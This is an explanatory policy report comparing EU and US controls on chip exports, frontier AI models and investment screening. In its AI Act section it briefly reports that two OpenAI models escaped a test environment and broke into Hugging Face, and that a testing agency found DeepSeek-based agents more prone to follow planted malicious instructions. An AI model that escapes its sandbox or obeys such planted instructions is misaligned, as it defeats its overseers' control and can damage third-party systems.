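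The Wassenaar list already covered EUV machines, because it includes any lithography machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. The Dutch government could therefore stop their sale without a new law. In 2019 it let a licence for a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC, expire. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

Immersion machines escaped because of a constant in a formula. The list estimates the smallest pattern that a machine can print as follows:

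smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and for ASML's immersion machines it is 1.35. K stands for how skilfully the chipmaker uses the machine. The Wassenaar entry sets K at 0.35, which gives a resolution of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The control covers only machines that can resolve 45 nanometres or less, so these machines are not on the list. In practice, chipmakers can print features finer than 50 nanometres, and they can make still finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times.

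In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national controls in a letter to parliament that named neither China nor ASML. The rule took effect on 1 September. It covered immersion machines based on their overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the layer below, which matters because multiple exposures work only if the patterns line up. The limit was 1.50 nanometres, so ASML needed a licence to export its NXT:2000i and later models, but not the slightly less accurate NXT:1980i.

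ASML could keep shipping for a time under licences from the Dutch government, but at the start of 2024 it announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. In September 2024 the government extended the control to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i by raising the overlay limit to 2.40 nanometres. The US had already claimed authority over some sales of these two models, so ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government. In April 2025 the Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to the controls.

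The common EU list then adopted part of the Dutch rule. Its item 3B501 uses a K of 0.25, which lowers the calculated feature size of an immersion machine to about 36 nanometres, and keeps the original overlay limit of 1.50. On those criteria, only the Dutch list covers the NXT:1980i. The 2025 update also covers some machines for depositing and etching material, and pellicles, the thin membranes that protect EUV masks from dust. According to AEB, the November 2026 update added more equipment for EUV lithography and machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers.

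Under a Dutch licence requirement, the government examines each application, considering the machine, the customer and the likely use, and can approve one sale to China and refuse another. It has given three aims for its controls: to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The first aim fits easily within Article 9's public-security ground, but the last looks more like industrial policy, which Article 9 does not mention.

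The government also has some influence over machines that have already left. A lithography machine needs spare parts and software updates for many years, and the EU list covers specially designed components and software for using the equipment. The list exempts the minimum software needed to maintain a machine whose export the authorities approved. A machine that reached China before it needed a licence never had that approval, so on a strict reading its updates now need a licence.

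Delay weakened the Dutch controls. Almost six months passed between Schreinemacher's letter and the rule taking effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was filling old orders from Chinese customers it had previously been unable to supply in full. Even so, those customers received many machines before the controls tightened.

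### Who should decide?

The Regulation is based on the EU's exclusive power over trade, but the 27 national governments each make their own licensing decisions because national security is their responsibility.

The Commission argues that uniform controls are more effective and transparent and give businesses the same conditions across the EU, according to Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body. Finland's foreign ministry argues much the same, even though Finland has its own chip list. A shared list also makes it harder for a foreign government to pressure a single member state, as the US and China have both done with the Netherlands.

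Governments that want to keep control of licensing can point out that their own intelligence services know the end users, and that retaliation may fall on one country's companies. They can also cite the Netherlands, which controlled immersion lithography machines two years before the EU did and could not have done so if it had needed every member state's consent. Common licensing would also let governments with no lithography industry vote on ASML's sales.

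But a national decision on ASML affects chip supply and relations with China for the whole Union, and the other 26 governments have no formal say in it. More consultation before a state acts would partly address this without moving licensing decisions to Brussels. The Commission's 2024 white paper took this approach, proposing a political forum on export controls and advance coordination of national lists while leaving individual licences with the member states.

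Since its communication on economic security in December 2025, the Commission has continued to use its existing powers and does not appear to have proposed a new regulation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records seven delegated acts under the 2021 Regulation. In August 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for an overall evaluation of the Regulation, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Export Control News*. In the white paper, that evaluation was planned for early 2025. Finland has also been consulting on changes to its own export-control law.

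The Commission relied on commitments from all the member states for the "500" series, so Russia can no longer block an entry. A single EU government presumably still can, an issue left for the evaluation to settle. If one refuses, the others have to go back to using national lists.

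## What must a model satisfy before it is offered in the EU or the US?

A developer doesn't need government permission to release a frontier model in either the EU or the US. In the EU, the developer has legal duties before and after release, and the Commission can require it to withdraw the model. In the US, the federal government asks developers to let it test their most capable models before release, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but both arrangements are voluntary.

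### When the AI Act applies to a model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train. This threshold is a hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

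A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether or not it charges. It can supply the model through a download, an app or hosted access. A Californian company that opens its chatbot to users in Lyon has therefore placed the underlying model on the EU market, even if the weights never leave a server in Oregon. Export law is hard to apply to hosted access, but the EU rule avoids that difficulty because it depends on where the company offers the model.

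A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model off the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company takes on the duties for the model.

The EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before release. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that sells the same model to the French army and to accounting firms still has to comply, because the model's use is not exclusively military.

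All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

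### The duties above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 had about 37 billion active parameters (the weights used for each token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is well under the threshold, although V3 competed with models that probably exceeded it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act.

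The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies book chips for a large training run months ahead, so they usually know before training starts whether they will reach it. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

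Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate each model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and intrusion.

The Act doesn't specify which tests a model has to pass or how much risk is acceptable. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets its own limits for acceptable risk in a written framework and must explain in a report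 on each model why the model is within them. The signatory sends that report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

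Companies don't have to sign the Code, but they must still comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions. The Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over model providers are in Articles 91 to 93. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the provider's normal interface or other technical means, including access to the source code.

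Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

A provider must comply when the Commission requests these measures, and can be fined if it doesn't. The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to giving false information or refusing access for an evaluation. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and can challenge the fine at the EU's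 Court of Justice.

The EU supervises models mainly after release, with some reporting beforehand. Developers don't need the AI Office to approve their report on a new model, or even respond to it, before releasing the model. They can therefore release models faster than under a licensing system, but an unsafe model could have millions of users before officials finish reading the report.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

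The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and its power to fine took effect, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, mostly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes 高 lists postpones the duties on frontier models.

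The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

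When a journalist asked on 11 September about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. The Commission doesn't appear to have done so yet, or to have fined a model provider. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

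One of those incidents also suggests a weakness in the reporting duty. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but nobody could yet fine a company for neglecting it. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model still in testing. The Act exempts testing before release, but one of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

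### The US voluntary framework

Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision is based on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, not on its training compute. A small model that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore be covered, while a much larger one whose main danger is its knowledge of biology might not be.

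A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have allowed 90 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the delay may still exceed 30 days, because general release usually comes after the partners have had access.

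The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before the order. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The new framework may build on that work. CAISI has the broader set of tests, but the NSA decides which models the framework covers.

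On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it did not publish it or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could have trouble giving the AI Office access under Article 92.

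The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section, and another provision preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. The directive against Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act, so the Commerce Department could say that it did not conflict with the order.

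Some American states have binding rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about a model before deploying it and to report critical safety incidents. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. Like the AI Act, SB 53 does not require approval before release.

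### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page set of promises about how companies control their models. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check those controls and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

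The original Accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

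The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a reasonable priority after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the companies write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors have no set date to finish. The terms made public so far don't commit the companies to publishing what the auditors find.

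The two sets of commitments attracted different companies:

| Company | EU Code of Practice (first list, August 2025) | White House Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
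| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the list | Did not sign |

Meta refused to sign the European Code, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then devised the American Accord and circulated the draft. The Accord suits a company with Meta's objections because it is less detailed than the Code and no regulator enforces it.

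### What happens if a company declines?

A company that refuses to sign the Accord or join the testing framework breaks no law. The Accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Neither company appears to have suffered for not signing.

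An analysis on Mondaq suggests that letting the government test a new model could be "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The events of June make this plausible, since OpenAI's executives already knew what an order could do when the government asked them to limit GPT-5.6.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that it adapts quickly and that companies have their own reasons to be careful. The day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, objects to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation, arguing that a race between developers leads to unsafe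 decisions.

Developers could reasonably prefer the European system in one respect. Its duties are heavier, but a company can read them, dispute them and appeal. In the US, a company has fewer written obligations but much less idea what the government will do if it dislikes a model.

### Chinese models

The AI Act's duties do not depend on where a developer is from. If Alibaba offers in the EU a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, just as OpenAI must. Publishing the weights does not exempt it, and it must also have a representative in the EU. These duties are hard to enforce against a Chinese laboratory with no European offices or revenue, because it has little to lose from a fine and European users can go on downloading its weights from other websites.

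Some European authorities have acted against particular Chinese services under other laws. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful content because it sent personal data to China. In July, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration, citing security. The two data-protection measures concerned personal data that reached DeepSeek's servers, so an Italian company could still download the weights and run the model in Milan without sending data to China.

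The US has no general ban on offering or using Chinese models, but it restricts their use in government because of their origin. The Navy told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek in January 2025, and Texas banned it from state devices the same month. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 then directed the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. CAISI also tests Chinese models, which it can download without the developer's agreement. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on American frontier models.

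The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go further by generally barring federal agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. Private companies could still use Chinese models for their own business.

A government buyer has good reason to care about a model's origin, since a Chinese company might have to cooperate with its country's intelligence services. But origin is a poor substitute for testing. An American model can have the same weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models, and a customer who runs open weights on its own servers removes at least the risk that its data will go to China.

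### One new model in both systems

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training will take 3 × 10^25 operations, or about 44 days on 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed. The company has signed both the European Code and the American Accord and intends to sell hosted access worldwide.

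The company settles the plan on 4 January 2027. It already knows that the model will pass 10^25 operations, so it should notify the Commission by 18 January, before training begins. The Code then gives it four weeks to confirm its safety framework. The company has no equivalent duty in the US, and the model is too small for California's law. The company can ask the US government whether the NSA is likely to treat the model as covered, but the answer depends on how well the model can hack, which nobody will know until the model exists.

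**Training and testing, February to April.** The company trains the model from 1 February to mid-March and starts its own evaluations. The Code normally also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find qualified evaluators. The NSA finds that the model is covered, and the company gives the US government access for 30 days from 1 April. The European AI Office has no such test period. It could ask questions, but the company would not have to wait for it to finish.

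In May, the company gives early access to a few "trusted partners", businesses that it chose with the US government. If one of them is a German bank, this probably places the model on the EU market, because a single commercial customer can be enough. The company should then have its report ready for the AI Office in May, a month before the public launch.

Once the model is released in June, anyone in the EU or the US can use it, and neither government has approved it. If a European customer later trains it further, using more than a third of the original computing power, or 10^25 operations, then under the Commission's guidelines that customer counts as the provider of a new model. The original company remains responsible for its own version.

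In July, attackers get around the safeguards and use the model to damage a Spanish water company's control systems beyond repair. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The Accord's published terms don't require the developer to tell the US government anything, though it might well do so under its agreement with CAISI. The developer's auditor would report to the board.

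**Correction or withdrawal from August onwards**

The AI Office asks for the company's test results and finds them inadequate, so the Commission evaluates the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the likely next step is a structured dialogue in which the company offers better safeguards. If that fails, the Commission can request a withdrawal and fine the company if it refuses. The company would have to stop offering the model in the EU but could keep selling it in the US. It could sort its customers by location and billing address. This is much easier than sorting them by nationality, which the June directive required.

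In the US, the voluntary framework and the Accord do not give any official the power to order a model's withdrawal. The Commerce Department could send another letter requiring a licence for foreign users, on the disputed theory that their access is an export. It could not use that theory to stop American citizens from using the model at home, even if they were misusing it.

If the company had published the weights in June, the Commission could still make it take down the file, but the attackers would keep their copy.

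## How do the two sides screen investors in chips and AI?

A foreign company that wants to buy an American chip designer may have to clear the deal with a committee of federal agencies, and the president can block it. In the EU, the member state where the target is based decides whether to allow the deal. From 17 January 2028, every member state must require foreign investors to get authorisation before buying into chip companies or developers of the most powerful AI models. The US also restricts American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, while the EU has only asked its member states to review such investments.

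### What an investor gains without an export

Suppose a foreign state fund buys a quarter of a chip designer in Grenoble and appoints a director to its board. The director reads the product plans, learns which customers are unhappy and votes on where to build the next factory. Export law applies if the director takes controlled design files back to the fund's country, but most of what a board discusses isn't on any control list. An owner with more influence can also move research abroad or favour one customer when chips are scarce.

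Ownership is also harder to reverse than a series of shipments, which an export authority can stop halfway. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the EU's new investment screening law, gives this difficulty as the reason for checking deals in advance. Many of the risks arise as soon as the investor gains influence, and nobody can take back what the investor has learned.

### How the US reviews a foreign buyer

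The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that make critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. It can review these smaller stakes only if they give the investor more than a financial return, such as a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

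Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Buyers still have a good reason to file, because CFIUS can review a deal years after it closes, and clearance normally prevents that. Some deals require a filing at least 30 days before closing. Under one test, based on export law, an investor generally has to file if the target would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor's country.

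A Chinese investor seeking a board seat at a designer of H100-class chips would therefore have to file with CFIUS. The filing duty for investors in AI laboratories has been less clear since BIS deleted the export control entry for model weights in November 2026. The weights covered by that entry probably counted as critical technology while it was in force. A foreign investor in a frontier laboratory may now have no duty to file on that ground, although CFIUS can still review the deal.

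CFIUS has 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it usually negotiates conditions, which might keep the foreign owner out of certain laboratories or guarantee supplies to the US government. If conditions aren't enough, it refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit a deal or order a buyer to sell, but many buyers withdraw first. Courts cannot review the president's findings, though a 2014 appeals court ruling entitles the parties to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

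Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from some of these rules, but no EU country is on the list. A European fund might benefit from the Known Investor Program. In February, the Treasury asked for comments on the program and ideas for streamlining reviews in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

### The EU's new screening law

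The EU's current framework, Regulation 2019/452, lets member states and the Commission exchange information and comments on foreign investments but doesn't oblige any state to screen them. The Parliament approved its replacement in May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026). The new Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. The 2019 framework remains in place until then.

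The new law requires every member state to have a screening system, which will change little in practice because all 27 already have one. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) notes that Cyprus introduced the last in April. Barth, Kemp and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, consider the compulsory standstill a larger change. It forbids the parties to close a deal in certain sectors before the authorities have approved it.

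The standstill applies to targets that produce, research or develop semiconductor technology, from design software and lithography tools to the special chemicals used in chip factories. There is no performance threshold, so a company that makes simple sensors for washing machines is covered. The law also covers businesses that develop, make or sell items on the EU's export-control list, so a foreign buyer would need authorisation to take over a Frankfurt dealer that sells H100s.

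For AI, the compulsory scope is narrower. It covers research and development in two areas:

- general-purpose models, and systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
- general-purpose models with systemic risk, and systems based on them

The second area uses the AI Act's category, so a foreign takeover of a Paris laboratory that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations normally needs authorisation. A takeover of a company with a small model that only analyses X-rays needs authorisation only if national law requires it.

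The words "AI systems based on such models" could cover many more companies. Read literally, the law covers a ten-person start-up in Lisbon that builds a legal assistant on one of OpenAI's frontier models, because its product is a system based on a model with systemic risk. But the law also requires the start-up's technology to be "specifically related" to such a system, so an authority might exclude a company that has added little more than a user interface. A cautious buyer would ask the authority before buying such a company.

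A data centre falls under the standstill if the member state has judged its operator to be critical digital infrastructure, not merely because it is full of AI chips. The compulsory rule leaves out greenfield investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new business instead of buying one. CFIUS generally can't review these either, apart from some property deals near sensitive sites. A Chinese laboratory could open an office in Munich and hire engineers from a local company without triggering either rule.

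### Advice from Brussels, a decision in the capital

A national authority has 45 calendar days to decide whether a deal needs an in-depth investigation. The Regulation sets no common time limit for the investigation itself. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of certain deals, including those in the compulsory sectors whose investor is controlled by a foreign government. The other member states then have 20 days to comment and the Commission has 30 days to give an opinion, or longer if they ask for more information.

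The host state must wait for these deadlines to pass before it decides. It must give the opinion "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it doesn't have to follow it. The final text leaves the decision with the host state, whereas the Parliament's 2025 negotiating position would have let the Commission step in when member states disagreed about a deal. The host state may prohibit a deal only if imposing conditions can't address the risk. The parties can challenge the decision in court.

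National rules must not discriminate between non-EU countries, so an American buyer of the Paris laboratory needs the same authorisation as a Chinese one. The outcome may still differ, because authorities have to consider whether an investor is likely to pursue a foreign government's policies, and whether its home country can make it share information for intelligence purposes without due process.

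### Emcore and Elmos

On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware-registered company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell within 180 days a chip business that it had bought from Emcore, a Californian manufacturer. The business makes indium phosphide chips, which are used in fibre-optic equipment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had found that HieFo might gain access to Emcore's know-how and divert chips from American customers. The sale had closed 20 months earlier for about $2.9 million, a small sum for a chip deal, but CFIUS has no minimum deal value.

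Germany blocked a larger sale in November 2022. Elmos, which makes chips for cars, had agreed to sell its Dortmund factory for about €85 million to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese parent. German officials had signalled that they would approve the sale, but the cabinet prohibited it after about ten months of review. The 2019 Regulation covers only investments made directly by investors from outside the EU, so the Commission and other EU governments probably had no formal say over a Swedish buyer.

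The new Regulation also covers purchases through a foreign investor's EU subsidiary, so Silex would presumably have to wait for German authorisation. Germany would have to notify the Commission and the other 26 governments within 15 days of the filing if the Chinese government controlled the parent company, whether through shares or significant funding. The Commission could propose conditions or warn that several similar purchases together posed a risk, but the German government would still make the decision.

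If the target also had a subsidiary in Austria, the Austrian government could screen that part of the deal. The two governments would have to coordinate, but one could approve its part while the other refused. A buyer of an American company faces a single decision for the whole country.

Whether the US blocks a foreign takeover may depend heavily on who is president. Joe Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025, and Trump allowed it five months later in return for a "golden share" that gave the government special rights. In the EU, the greater danger is that a lenient national government approves a deal other member states fear. The Commission's draft Industrial Accelerator Act would add an EU-level review of certain high-value investments, according to Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes*, but this review would run alongside national screening.

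### American money in Chinese AI

CFIUS has no authority over an American venture fund's investment in a laboratory in Hangzhou. Such a fund often brings management advice, contacts and a good reputation as well as money, and these help the laboratory recruit staff and find customers. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

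The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has restricted investments in chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, since 2 January 2025. It applies to Americans and the foreign companies they control. Investors work out for themselves whether the rules prohibit a deal, because the Treasury doesn't approve each one in the way CFIUS does for inbound investments. If a deal is allowed but must be reported, they have until 30 days after closing to report it.

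The US Treasury's regulations, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, sort Chinese AI developers by what their systems are for and how much computation was used to train them. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing these tests with a ban on investing in a developer of any AI system.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force, early December 2026 | October 2026 proposal |
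|---|---|---|
| AI meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify | Prohibited |
| A smaller system intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Notify | Prohibited |
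| Any other AI system | Unrestricted | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which puts it in the band that requires only notification. If its developer had no larger model and no military purpose, an American fund could buy a stake and tell the Treasury afterwards. For chips, the current programme uses criteria from the export rules. It bans investment in Chinese companies that design chips in the upper band of 3A090, but generally requires only notification for investment in companies that design simpler chips.

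The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or fewer than five a month, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The low number may mean that American investors had largely left these sectors already, or that some didn't report. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026) mentions a $200,000 fine in July against an American company whose subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics firm without reporting it.

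### From thresholds to a flat ban

The US outbound investment programme rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke, until Congress put it into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro's regime was in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also added hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the sectors covered.

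Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with a CFIUS budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act will also let investors ask the Treasury confidentially whether a planned deal is prohibited. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the Act left the existing regulations in force until the Treasury writes new ones.

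The Treasury published its proposal for those regulations on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the AI ban as significantly more restrictive than the current rules. The ban would cover humanoid robots, self-driving cars and anything else that runs on a model, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposal would exempt investments of up to $50,000 and many purely financial ones, such as buying listed shares. The public can comment until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue the final rule by 13 March 2027.

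Rhodium Group attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for any single benchmark for advanced models to keep up. V3's success on relatively little computation supports that view. A flat ban, however, treats a start-up making warehouse robots like a frontier laboratory. The Treasury would also lose the notifications it uses to learn about smaller AI deals, and Chinese companies could still look for money elsewhere.

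The proposal also responds to the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of the deal after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposed rule would classify a company by where it mainly does business, regardless of its formal headquarters, and would expressly cover agent software.

### Europe asks for information first

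On 15 January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. It asked them to include deals going back to January 2021 and to submit a full report by 30 June 2026. The recommendation isn't binding. It names no target country, sets no compute threshold and doesn't recommend any bans.

The Commission wanted to find out whether European investment was leaking sensitive technology before deciding whether to restrict that investment. This approach is defensible, because a ban imposes costs straight away and nobody had good data on the risk, but it is slow. The Commission doesn't appear to have proposed binding controls since the reports fell due.

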